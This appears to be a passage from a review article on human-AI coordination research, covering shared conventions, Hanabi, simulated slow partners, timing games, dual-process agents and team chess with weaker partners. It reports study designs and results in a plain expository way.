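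In the model, the speaker also has beliefs about the whole community, which change more slowly than beliefs about one partner. To test this, Hawkins and colleagues put 92 people into groups of four. Each pair in a group described four tangrams over 16 trials, and then everyone changed partners. Descriptions got shorter with each partner and longer again after each change, but people's first descriptions for each new partner were shorter than those for the previous one. People also came to use labels that were similar within their group but different from other groups' labels, which practice at describing pictures would not explain.

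An agent could follow the same pattern by beginning with a message that works without any convention, shortening it only after it has succeeded, and returning to the long form with a newcomer. The person then learns the short form without a separate lesson, because it is part of a message they have already understood. Hawkins and colleagues note that a word that fits only one figure, such as "skater", is more likely to last as messages get shorter than "leg", which people use for several.

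People can also combine short labels. In *Emergence of compositional abstractions*, one partner told another how to rebuild towers of blocks. Early instructions described where each block went, for example by saying to place two blocks side by side. By the end, "long C 3 spots to right" was enough for a whole tower. The builder could understand a new combination of shape and position.

Language models can form conventions with one another but have had trouble forming them with people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, pairs described ten tangrams over five rounds. Pairs of people improved from 81 to 93 per cent correct while cutting their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 copies improved from 56 to 99 per cent, but their descriptions were still 56 words long in the last round. When a person was paired with GPT-5, accuracy rose from 54 to only about 70 per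 cent.

People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, while the model tended to describe their geometry. The researchers therefore told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions short and shorten them as the game went on. Messages in the mixed pairs became as short as those between people, but accuracy rose only a little and stayed well below that of human pairs, which shows that a short message can still be hard for a person to learn. The model's comparisons may not have been the ones a person would make. The experiments date from late 2025, and newer models may do better.

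### Measuring conventions in Hanabi

In a description game, anyone can watch the words change. Conventions in Hanabi are harder to observe, because "this card is red" sounds the same whether or not it also means "play it". Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, look for the extra meaning in how often plays succeed. For every card someone plays, they calculate the literal failure probability, which is the chance that the card does not fit on the stacks, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. Then

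convention gap = average literal failure probability − share of plays that failed.

In their example, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and is not a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. The player can also see one red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 in the partner's hand or the discard pile.

| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies left | Fits now? |
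|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

Three of the eight remaining copies fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. If players who took this risk failed only 10 per cent of the time, the gap on those plays would be 52.5 percentage points. In this example, the player's other cards carry no hints. Hinted cards affect which copies are left, so the full calculation covers every possible hand.

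Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

- the shuffle is fair;
- the player uses only the literal record of the game and the cards in view;
- the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content.

A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its colour or rank meets the third condition. Every deal that fits the hints then remains equally likely, so the literal probabilities are correct, and the player cannot improve on them by choosing cards cleverly. A partner who prefers to hint playable cards breaks the condition, because after such a hint success is more likely than the count of copies implies.

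If the first two conditions hold, a gap other than zero shows that the partner's choices carried extra information. It doesn't show how much information they carried or whether the players shared a convention. A player who plays only cards that are certain to succeed has a gap of zero, whatever the partner means. In one simulation, a program always played the newest card its partner had just hinted. Its gap was +15.5 points, although 31 per cent of its plays failed.

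Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to 425 games between people on the website hanab.live, to games that 228 people played with three AI programs in a 2017 study, and to simulated games among seven rule-based programs. In the human–AI games, the figures cover only the cards that people played.

| Who played | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
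| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Humans with AI partners | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| – with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| – with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| – with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| AI pairs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The result for AI pairs mainly reflects caution, since 82 per cent of their plays were certain to succeed. It does not show that AI agents can't use conventions. Off-belief learning agents, which read more into hints at each higher level, rose from +1.6 points at level 1 to +21.7 at level 5. Human pairs and people with AI partners came from different populations, so the difference between +26.2 and +16.4 may not be due to the partner.

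Comparing the three AI partners is more informative, because the study assigned one at random for each game. Outer gives hints that tell the person something new. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Full does the same and also interprets the person's hints as signals to play or discard. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, by 19.7 points on average. Intentional had a similar advantage over Outer.

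Outer's hints ruled out more possibilities across the whole hand (39 per cent, against about 36 for the other two). But when people played a card straight after a hint, they failed 31 per cent of the time with Outer and about 8 per cent with the others. Hints that fitted what people did next helped more than hints with more literal information. Half of the participants played no more than two games, so many of them probably already expected a hint to be an invitation to play, rather than learning this from the program.

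There is little evidence on how fast people learn Hanabi conventions. Among 20 hanab.live players with at least ten games each, the gap grew by about 0.18 points per game, though the estimate is uncertain and growth could be close to zero. Fukushima and colleagues give no estimate for people playing with AI partners, because the calculation failed their reliability checks.

### Conventions that a community teaches

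The hanab.live community publishes a system of conventions and teaches it to players. The gap of +26.2 points therefore applies to play with taught conventions, not to what two casual players would work out for themselves.

Fukushima and Puphal compared these games with off-belief learning agents in 21 kinds of situation. People and agents were most alike when a player played a card right after a colour hint about it. The hint doesn't give the card's rank, so the play is risky if the player takes the hint literally. Yet the gap was +40.9 points for people and +40.3 for level 5 agents. A single rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable, would explain most of this. The situation contributes three quarters of level 5's total gap.

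For the conventions that both people and agents use, the average difference between them fell from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2. People were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2, so the later levels of inference did little to make the agents more like people. But this comparison leaves out 11 situations in which people had a larger gap than any agent level. With those included, the difference kept falling slightly after level 2.

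People's main advantage was in hints that point to a card other than the one touched. When they played a card just after a colour hint about a different one, their gap was +61.3 points, compared with +13.7 for level 5. The clearest cases were 193 plays of cards that no hint had touched. Their literal failure probability was 69.6 per cent, but only 5.7 per cent failed. These plays match the finesse, a convention the community teaches. In the two-player version, a player hints about one card to tell the partner to play another from an agreed position in the hand. Level 5 agents rarely attempted anything similar.

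Fukushima and Puphal found nearly the same pattern in 1,858 other games, but those games came from the same community. The games show that people can learn to use the finesse reliably, but they don't show how long it takes. In the example with conventions A and B, these players have already finished their learning rounds and can use what they learned with any other member of the community.

A beginner may not need the whole system to be a useful partner. When level 2 agents played with level 5 agents, they averaged 22.8 points, slightly less than the 23.5 that level 2 agents scored with copies of themselves. Both partners' gaps were close to level 2's usual value, as if the pair relied mainly on conventions that both knew. The higher levels therefore seem to add to the simpler conventions instead of replacing them. If a system for people had the same structure, a learner could start with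 the colour-hint rule and learn the finesse later.

However, an agent can do harm if it overestimates how many conventions its partner knows. When a level 1 partner gave a colour hint, the level 5 agent often took it as a signal to play a card, and 13.3 per cent of the plays it made straight afterwards failed, compared with about 1 per cent when it was paired with a copy of itself. The mixed pair averaged 19.3 points, whereas two level 1 agents averaged 21.1. An agent therefore has to find out which conventions its partner knows before relying on them.

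Fukushima and Puphal also tested what happens when agents can't use some of their conventions. Blocking the kind of play that contributed most to level 5's gap lowered the score by 0.39 points out of 24.1. Blocking equally many plays at random lowered it by 0.27, so little of the loss came from the convention itself. The agents often conveyed the same meaning another way, for instance by playing the card a turn later. Blocking the top eight kinds of play together lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than twice the sum of the eight separate losses. A designer could probably leave out one hard-to-learn convention without losing much performance, but not many at once.

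### Training agents to use conventions that are easy to learn

Changing partners regularly, which favours convention B over A, can also be used as a training method. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) trained a speaker to describe an object in two letters so that a listener could pick it out of five. There were 32 objects, in eight colours and four shapes. In a structured code, the first letter stands for the colour and the second for the shape. If "bg" means a black square, "hg" a blue square and "bd" a black star, a learner can work out that "hd" means a blue star. A learner needs 12 rules, one for each colour and shape, to cover all 32 objects, whereas an unstructured code requires 32 separate facts. New listeners learned a structured code much faster than one with the same messages assigned at random.

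Li and Bowling then replaced the listener with an untrained one every 6,000 training steps, using 50 listeners in all. The speaker's code became easier for new listeners to learn than the code of a speaker who had kept one listener throughout. It was also better structured, scoring 0.59 compared with 0.51 on a measure of how closely differences between messages follow differences between objects, where 1 is a perfectly structured code. Both speakers were understood about 97 per cent of the time, so measuring success alone would not have revealed the difference.

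Having more listeners did not strengthen the effect. The structure score was about 0.56 when ten listeners were replaced one after another, and 0.59 when all ten were replaced at once. Li and Bowling suggest that sudden changes push the speaker to vary its messages and so find better codes. Gradual replacement may also help less because most listeners already know the code, so the speaker gains little from making it easy for the newcomer. An agent trained with a wide range of experienced partners may therefore still use conventions that beginners find hard. The listeners in these experiments were neural networks that practised on thousands of examples, and a code that suits them might not suit a person.

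An agent can also spare people some learning by adapting to them. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, separate the rules of a task from the habits of a partner. Their agent chooses action *a* in situation *s* with partner *i* with probability

π_i(a | s) = g_task(a | s) · g_i(a | z) / Z_i,

where g_task is shared across partners, g_i belongs to one partner, *z* is a summary of the situation that the task part passes on, and Z_i makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training pushes g_task towards the average of the best responses to all the training partners.

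Suppose the restaurant game has a third restaurant that is always closed. Half of the training partners go to Luigi's and half to Fabio's, so g_task assigns a probability of one half to each and zero to the closed restaurant. The agent then only has to learn which of the two a new partner prefers. In simulations, agents built this way generally adapted to new partners faster than agents without the separation.

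Shih and colleagues also tested whether people keep their habits when the task changes. Twenty-three pairs tried to pick the same rewarded option without communicating. After five tries at three problems, each pair faced three new ones. Two of these had two equally good options, so pairs could not choose between them from the rules alone. Pairs did much better on their first try when the good options were the same two as in an earlier problem. A designer who gives an agent new tasks can therefore save people effort by keeping familiar choices recognisable.

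The agents mostly practised with simulated partners, and the method reduces how much the agent has to learn but not how much the person does. Sriraman and colleagues also concentrate on making the agent adaptable. An adaptable agent helps most when the person's habits are good enough to keep. If a better convention exists, someone still has to teach it to the person.

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) comes closer to training an agent whose conventions people can pick up. The researchers trained a model on simulated description games like those with tangrams, in which the speaker sees the earlier descriptions and the listener's guesses. They rewarded it for being understood and for keeping its messages short. Such models had not formed conventions without this training, but afterwards they did so with human listeners. The model always gave the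 descriptions, so the experiment does not show whether it could pick up a convention that a person proposed.

None of these methods directly rewards an agent for how quickly a person learns. A designer could do this by adding up all the points a beginner and the agent earn, starting with their first round together, instead of scoring them only after practice. Over 30 rounds, that total would be 228 for convention B and 140 for convention A. Training would need far more games than people could play, so the designer would also need simulated beginners who learn at a human pace and find the same things difficult as people do.

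## Training with partners who react slowly

A designer who wants simulated partners with human limits can start with reaction time, because psychologists have measured it for decades. A delay of a fifth of a second in one partner's responses can also spoil cooperation, even if the two share every convention.

In the lunar-landing game that Simmons and colleagues built, one player fires the main engine, which slows the fall, and the other fires the side thrusters, which keep the craft upright. Suppose the craft starts to tip at 30 degrees per second. A program that responds within one 20-millisecond frame starts correcting the tilt after 0.6 degrees, while a person who needs 200 milliseconds starts after 6 degrees. The main engine pushes along the craft's axis, so by then it is also pushing the craft sideways, and the person has to correct the drift as well as the tilt.

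An agent that trains with partners who react instantly can learn to keep the main engine running through a wobble, because those partners always straighten the craft at once. A human partner straightens it too late. Training with slow partners can teach the agent to brake earlier, while the craft is upright, and to leave time for a late response.

### Building a slow partner

Simmons and colleagues trained each simulated partner alone, with control of all the thrusters and the same score that people play for. A filter between the program and the game delayed what the program saw and did. Suppose the craft starts to tip at time zero and each delay is near the middle of its range. The program sees the tilt after 95 milliseconds, and its response takes another 70 to reach the thruster, which fires at 165. The program must hold that input for at least 80 milliseconds, about the shortest key press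 a person can make. It also needs 135 milliseconds from when the thruster fires before it can choose a new input, which again takes 70 to carry out, so its second correction starts at about 370 milliseconds. By then, a program without these limits could have changed its input 18 times. Letting go of a key requires no recovery, because stopping takes less mental effort than starting.

The delays also vary from one response to the next. A person's reaction times are usually similar, but some are much longer because attention sometimes lapses. To simulate this, Simmons and colleagues add two random numbers, one from a narrow bell curve and the other from an exponential distribution, which usually gives small values but occasionally gives large ones. For processing and recovery, the exponential part averages 30 milliseconds and exceeds 90 about one time in twenty. For the movement itself, it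 averages only 10 milliseconds, because a key press varies little once a person has decided on it. Each simulated partner has its own typical delays.

The filter also hides small changes in speed and tilt. The program keeps seeing the last value it registered until the true value has moved far enough away. For speed, the change has to reach

max(0.02, *w* · |last registered speed|),

where *w* is between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on the partner. A partner with *w* = 0.1 that has registered a speed of 0.5 continues to see 0.5 until the true speed reaches 0.45 or 0.55. Gradual changes therefore add up until the partner notices them. The minimum of 0.02 matters during the landing, when a tenth of a very low speed would be too small for anyone to see. The threshold for tilt is lowest near upright, where people judge angles best. There it is between 0.6 and 1.1 degrees. The filter has a gap, however.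 The program still receives the exact rate at which the craft is turning, and could work out the true tilt from that.

Simmons and colleagues then trained the agent meant to work with people. It started from a program that could already fly the craft, and it controlled the main engine while one of 45 slow partners, chosen at random for each attempt, controlled the side thrusters. The partners had stopped learning, so the two could not develop a private code together. The agent could see which thruster its partner was firing, but the partner received no direct information about the main engine. The researchers withheld this because a partner with perfect frame-by-frame information would react better than any person, and the agent would come to rely on that.

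### How closely the slow partners resemble people

Twenty people who were new to the game each played ten rounds alone. The 45 slow programs and 45 programs without the limits played the same rounds. Simmons and colleagues measured 22 features of each player's style and calculated the energy distance between groups:

2 × (average difference between a member of one group and a member of the other) − (average difference within the first group) − (average difference within the second group).

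This is zero if the two groups have the same mix of styles. It was 4.12 between people and the slow programs, and 7.41 between people and the programs without limits. When the researchers split the human group in half at random, the halves were 1.19 apart on average, and 95 per cent of the splits gave a distance between 0.57 and 3.03. The slow programs are therefore closer to people, but still further away than people are from one another. These are some of the averages behind the distances:

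| | People | Slow programs | Programs without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.9 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Share of time with no key pressed | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |

With the limits, the programs' side-thruster presses lasted almost exactly as long as people's. But on five of the 22 features, the programs without limits were closer to people. For example, they left the controls alone about as much as people did, while the programs with limits kept pressing.

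The most worrying mismatch is in the time to correct a tilt, which the researchers measured from when the craft passed about 6 degrees. People took more than twice as long as the slow programs, which averaged 131 milliseconds. A response needs 140 to 190 milliseconds to take effect, so the programs must often have started responding before the craft reached that angle. They had learned to anticipate, which beginners mostly have not learned to do. An agent that trains with these programs may still rely on help sooner than a beginner can give it.

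The slow programs were also too alike, with a standard deviation of 50 in their scores compared with 211 for people. Some people landed reliably, while others hardly ever did. The human group was small and came from the researchers' own department and people connected to it. Everyone flew alone, so the comparison can't show whether people change their style when they have a partner.

### Results with unfamiliar partners

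Simmons and colleagues compared their method with three others. In joint training, two agents learn together. In population-based training, an agent practises with 45 others from a large group. In Fictitious Co-Play, an agent practises with partners saved at different stages of their own training. The researchers trained ten agents with each method and tested them with new partners of all four kinds.

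| Agent's training | With new partners of the kind it trained with | With the three other kinds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |
| Population-based | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
| Joint | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 |

Only the agents trained with slow partners scored higher with unfamiliar kinds of partner (266.6) than with the kind they trained with (203.4). But this overstates the benefit of their training, because every agent did worst with slow partners. The three kinds that were unfamiliar to these agents were all easier to work with, while the unfamiliar kinds for the other agents included the slow partners.

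On the paper's averages, the other agents also score higher with unfamiliar quick partners than with slow ones. Agents from population-based training go from about 193 points to 268, a gain of 75, and those from Fictitious Co-Play and joint training gain about the same. The rise of 63 therefore reflects the partners more than the training.

A comparison of two agents is fairer when both are given the same partners and neither has trained with partners of that kind. The last two columns of the table below show this comparison, using scores calculated from the published differences.

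| Rival's training | Rival with slow partners | Rival with kinds new to both | Slow-trained agent with those kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based | 192.9 | 267.9 | 263.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 182.6 | 257.6 | 261.6 |
| Joint | 173.5 | 247.3 | 274.8 |

Only the advantage over joint training is statistically significant in these columns. Practising with slow partners therefore didn't hurt the agents' performance with quick ones, but the agents didn't outperform the two strongest rivals either.

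Agents trained with slow partners scored 203.4 points when paired with slow partners. This was clearly higher than the score from joint training, but its advantage over Fictitious Co-Play was only just statistically significant. Their lead over population-based training could be due to chance, even though only they had practised with slow partners. One possible reason for the lack of a clear lead is that some slow partners fly so badly that no main-engine input can save the landing. Scores varied far more among the slow partners than among the others, with a standard deviation above 100 points compared with 7 to 29. Coordination efficiency, which accounts for a partner's limits, would show how much the agents could have improved.

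Simmons and colleagues plan to test the main claim, that this training makes agents better partners for people, in a study with 100 participants. Each person will play 20 rounds with each of the four types of agent, and 20 rounds alone before and after. The researchers will count the claim as supported only if their agent beats all three others. The study will also show whether the agents rank the same with people as they do in tests with other programs. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

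Many other experiments with people can't settle the question because they remove the difference in speed. In the tests for *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), the game moved on only after every player had acted, so the AI could not get ahead. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave every agent the same human-like way of moving. 62 people each rounded up animals with an agent, and the agents differed only in which animal they went for next. Self-play agents made the least human-like choices, but the routes people took did not differ significantly between partners. The researchers note that the shared way of moving may have hidden larger effects.

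### When a pause carries information

An agent may also misread a slow partner's silence. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) studied pauses with a simplified version of The Mind, a card game in which time is the only signal. Two players receive cards numbered from 1 to 100, one each on the first level and ten each on the tenth. Together they must play all the cards in ascending order, without taking turns or communicating. Playing a card while the partner still holds a lower one is an error.

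Suppose the last card was 40, each player has one card left, and yours is 52. A simple rule is to wait half a second for every number in the gap, so you would wait 6 seconds. If both players follow this rule at the same tempo, they never make an error.

A Bayesian player, who treats the silence as evidence, can go much sooner. The partner's card could be any of 59 numbers, and 48 of them are higher than 52, so the chance that yours is lower starts at 81 per cent. A partner with a 41 or 42 would probably play almost immediately, so those cards become less likely with every moment of silence. After *t* seconds, the probability that the partner's card is *k* is

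P(*k* | silence) ∝ P(*k*) · exp(−(*t* / (τ(*k* − *c*)))²),

where *c* is the last card played and τ is the partner's tempo in seconds per number, here 0.5. After about one second, the chance that your card is lower reaches 85 per cent, the level at which Yang and colleagues' Bayesian player acts. This player finishes sooner but accepts that some plays will be errors.

Both methods go wrong if the partner is slower than expected. If you hold 48 and wait half a second per number, you play after 4 seconds. A partner who holds 45 but takes a full second per number was going to wait for 5. Some of the programs in the study therefore updated their estimate of the tempo after every card:

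new estimate = 0.7 × old estimate + 0.3 × (seconds waited / gap between the cards).

If the partner consistently plays at a tempo of one second per number, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.65 after one play and to about 0.92 after five.

Yang and colleagues had 150 people play with five kinds of program: the simple and the Bayesian player, each with and without tempo updates, and one that played at random. Three computer-use agents, which work from screenshots, played through the same interface. Ten language models played in text. At each simulated step, the researchers told the model how long it had been waiting and asked it to choose between playing and waiting.

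People changed their approach to suit the partner. Their play was best described by a fixed waiting time when the partner was the random program or the simple one that never updated its tempo, and by Bayesian reasoning with the other partners. Bayesian reasoning also best described the play of the largest language models, but small models played as if at random. The computer-use agents could match people's success rate but took much longer. Some language models were faster and more successful than people, but their times are in simulated seconds, which exclude computing time.

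Yang and colleagues counted each player's errors separately to find out who adapted to whom. With the simple program that updated its tempo, people's error rate fell from 18.8 per cent in the first third of their cards to 12.6 per cent in the last third. With the Bayesian program that updated its tempo, it fell from 14.6 to 10.7 per cent. The programs' error rates changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from the people. One participant reported pausing between cards to get the partner to slow down.

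GPT-6 Astra's error rate hardly changed with the simple program (9.5 to 9.4 per cent) but fell from 10.0 to 7.2 per cent with the Bayesian one. Yang and colleagues conclude that it adapted little. That is convincing for the simple program, but the decrease with the Bayesian program is proportionally as large as the human one. However, this decrease comes from a third as many games, so it is harder to distinguish from chance. GPT-6 Astra also made fewer errors than people to begin with, and had less to gain from adapting.

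The language models' timing also depended on how often the researchers asked them for a decision. When a model had to decide every quarter of a second instead of every second, its waiting times could change considerably, even though the prompt still gave the elapsed time. Some models seem to have counted the requests instead of the seconds. Larger models' waiting times changed less. A developer who makes an agent check on its partner more often could therefore unintentionally make it wait less time.

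### Pairing a fast responder with a slow planner

The slow partner can also be the AI, since language models that reason at length can take far longer than people. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested such models in three games that continue whether or not the agent has finished thinking, including Overcooked with a scripted partner. A model that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 across the games when it had plenty of time per step, but 0.05 when it had an eighth as much. A model that always answered within the step dropped from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

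Their design, AgileThinker, runs both kinds of model at once. The planner reasons without interruption about a situation that may already be out of date. Towards the end of each step, the responder uses the current situation and whatever the planner has written so far to choose an action. AgileThinker scored 0.58 under the tightest time limit and 0.50 in the hardest games. In a test of Overcooked using wall-clock time, it scored 0.89, compared with 0.57 for the responder alone and 0 for the planner alone. But each step in that test lasted six minutes, so the result is weak evidence about working with someone who reacts in a fraction of a second.

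*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a quicker agent, DPT-Agent, which plays a harder version of Overcooked that advances four times a second. The agent chooses its actions with a finite-state machine, a fixed set of situations with a rule for what to do in each. In the background, a language model uses the recent history to describe the partner's habits and plans in words and to write guidelines for the agent. The model then turns these into short pieces of code that change the state machine's rules. Until the new code is ready, the agent keeps using the old rules.

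Zhang and colleagues first had language models choose every action in a kitchen without a partner, and all of them did worse than the state machine alone. Combining a model with the state machine helped slow reasoning models most. With scripted partners, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting averaged −43 points in a common agent design called ReAct and 55 in DPT-Agent.

The researchers also collected valid results from 68 students, who each played with four agents in one of two kitchens. All four used the same small language model and had a state machine for quick actions, so the test compares what the slow part does. The table shows average scores.

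| Agent | First kitchen | Second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99.0 | 115.0 |
| Reflexion, which also reviews its own mistakes | 97.8 | 119.7 |
| DPT-Agent without the description of the partner | 103.2 | 152.0 |
| Full DPT-Agent | 111.5 | 160.6 |

Reflecting in the background clearly helped in the second kitchen. Describing the partner added eight or nine points in each kitchen, but the standard errors are five to eight points, so this benefit is uncertain. In the second kitchen, people preferred the agent that didn't describe them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because it did slightly more of the work.

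Running a planner constantly takes a lot of compute, so an agent might call on it only when necessary. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) tested this in the shooting game Doom, with a small model that chose every action and a larger one that stepped in when the small one was uncertain or stuck. The game did not pause while the larger model planned, even when planning took 12 seconds. The agent explored more of the map when it stuck to the larger model's plans, but also when a fixed rule made it explore whenever it got stuck. Sticking to a plan may therefore have helped as much as the larger model's thinking did. No version reached the exit in 33 games.

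When a background planner changes the plan, a human partner sees the agent drop one job and start another without knowing why. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that could make such changes easier to follow. One copy of a language model reasons about the task while another reads its unfinished reasoning and writes a running summary for the user. The two share memory, so neither has to wait for the other to finish. Yakushev and colleagues tested their system on video, computer games and computer system monitoring, without any special training for these tasks. A written summary would suit joint tasks that leave a person time to read it, but in a kitchen that advances four times a second, the agent would have to show the change through its movements.

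## Moves and explanations that a weaker partner can follow

A slow partner can still make the right move if the agent leaves enough time, but a less skilled partner may not find it at all. An expert's best move can then be bad for the team, as when chess players copy an engine's move and cannot follow it up.

Suppose a chess engine and a weak partner play on the same side, and a coin toss before each move decides which of them makes it. A sharp move gives the team a 60 per cent chance of winning if whoever moves next finds the one good follow-up, and 30 per cent otherwise. A quiet move gives 54 per cent whoever moves next. The engine always finds the follow-up, and the partner finds it with probability *p*. After the sharp move, the team's chance of winning, in per cent, is

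½ × 60 + ½ × (60*p* + 30(1 − *p*)) = 45 + 15*p*.

If the partner finds the follow-up 30 per cent of the time, the sharp move is worth 49.5 and the quiet move 54, so the quiet move is better. The sharp move is better only if the partner finds the follow-up more than 60 per cent of the time. An engine that calculates as if it will make every move itself values the sharp move at 60 and wrongly chooses it.

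### Two team games

Hamade and colleagues studied this problem with two team versions of chess. In the tag-team game, each side has a strong engine and a weak player, and a coin toss decides which of them makes each move. In hand and brain, the engine names the type of piece to move and the weak player chooses the move.

The weak player was Maia, a neural network that imitates people. According to the University of Toronto's *New chess AI bridges gap between human and artificial intelligence*, Maia's developers trained a separate version for each of nine skill levels, each on 12 million online games. Maia correctly predicts more than half of people's moves, including many of their mistakes. Most of the team games used the version for players rated 1100 on the chess site Lichess, where even a rating of 1400 is below the median. The standard strong partner was Leela, an open-source engine that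 plays at a superhuman level.

Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of agent to replace Leela:

- The tree-search agent looks ahead through the moves that Maia considers likely, instead of those a strong engine would play.
- The expectation agent takes a few good candidate moves and uses Maia to predict what the weak players would do over the next two moves, one by each side. It then picks the candidate with the highest average chance of winning, allowing for the coin tosses.
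- The retrained agent starts as a copy of Leela and learns from 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia. Its judgement of a position therefore reflects what happens when a weak player makes some of the moves.

Each agent then teamed up with Maia against Leela and another copy of Maia. The table shows the percentage of points each team won, counting a draw as half a win. The last column shows how the agents did in ordinary chess against Leela, without partners.

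| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-search agent | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Expectation agent | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Retrained agent | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 (tag-team version), 4.5 (hand-and-brain version) |
| Another copy of Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

All three agents made better partners than Leela, although Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. The tree-search agent won almost no games alone but had the best score in hand and brain. A second Maia in the strong partner's place did very badly, so the agents had to be strong as well as take their partner into account.

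### Helping a partner or trapping an opponent

To find out how the agents won, Hamade and colleagues estimated how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the tag-team game, the expectation agent's own moves lowered that chance by an average of 1.37 percentage points, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. But the moves of its weaker partner, Maia, lowered it by only 3.37 points, 0.84 less than the 4.21 for Leela's Maia, which more than offset the agent's weaker moves.

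That difference can arise because the agent gives its partner easier positions or because it gives the opposing Maia harder ones. The researchers separated the two effects with simplified versions of the expectation agent. One looked only at the opponents' next move, so it could set traps but not plan for its partner, and it scored 62.5 per cent. The other assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' next move, so it did not set traps and planned only for its partner, and it scored 57.0 per cent. Both approaches worked, but exploiting the weak opponent worked better.

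The other two agents had more of their effect over longer stretches of the game. Even when the strong engines had made neither of the last two moves, the tree-search agent's Maia lost 0.56 points less per move than Leela's Maia, and the retrained agent's Maia lost 0.37 less. These agents had apparently steered the game towards positions that suited their side. The researchers found no sign that the retrained agent helped its partner's next move.

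In hand and brain, the weak player can also misunderstand the strong partner. The strong partner may name the knight with one move in mind, and the weak player may move a knight somewhere else. The tree-search agent reduced this problem by aiming for ordinary moves. In 60 per cent of turns, its intended move was the one Maia would have chosen anyway, compared with 44 per cent for Leela. Maia switched pieces on request but did not make the intended move in 14 per cent of turns with the tree-search agent and 21 per cent with Leela. These misunderstandings made the team's move about 2 points worse than if Maia had chosen freely.

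But agreement alone is not enough to win. A Maia that chose all its own moves scored only 40 per cent against the team of Leela and Maia, because a strong partner's corrections are valuable when the weak player carries them out. The tree-search agent's partner overall made moves about 0.2 points worse than Maia would have made alone. The agent's advantage came partly from its opponents, who lost 4.8 points on the move after one of its successful corrections, compared with 3.8 after one of Leela's. Only the expectation agent improved its partner's moves, by 0.3 points on average.

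Most cooperative tasks have no weak opponent to trap, so the most relevant chess result for a kitchen or an office is the 57.0 per cent from the version that only helped its partner, rather than the 66.5 per cent from the full agent.

### How well the agent must know its partner

The expectation agent predicted its partner's moves with the same program that made them, which no agent could do with a person. Hamade and colleagues tested a more realistic case with 23 versions of Maia, each adapted to imitate one Lichess player rated between 1400 and 1900. The agent predicted their moves with the general Maia for the nearest rating. Its median score was 53.3 per cent, and it was clearly ahead of Leela with 18 of the 23 partners. A rough model of the partner still helped, but most of the agent's advantage over Leela disappeared.

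The agents also coped better when their partner was weaker than expected than when it was stronger. All six agents designed for a Maia rated 1900, three for each game, still beat Leela when the weak players were rated 1100, but only three of the six designed for the weaker Maia won when the weak players were rated 1900. Hamade and colleagues suspect that agents expecting very weak players made poor moves to set traps that stronger players did not fall for. In Hanabi, by contrast, an agent did harm by overestimating how many conventions its partner knew, so whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate a partner depends on how the agent uses the estimate.

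An agent also has to adapt to its partner's particular mistakes, not just to the partner's general level. The researchers weakened another engine, Stockfish, until it played about as well as the 1100-rated Maia. With this partner, the expectation agent and the retrained agent designed for Maia each scored 44 per cent, less than Leela's team. An expectation agent designed for the weakened Stockfish scored 55 per cent. The weakened Stockfish lost about as often as Maia but made different mistakes from the ones Maia's agents had adapted to.

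These results show cooperation with models of people, and Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players to future work. Unlike Maia, a human partner might learn from the engine's moves, get tired or become annoyed with it. Maia may also imitate people less well in positions that they rarely reach on their own. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked this in games where each move came at random from either Maia's or Leela's suggestions. Maia still showed most of the human habits examined, such as favoring captures and checks. But it did not avoid backward moves more than Leela did, although people tend to overlook them.

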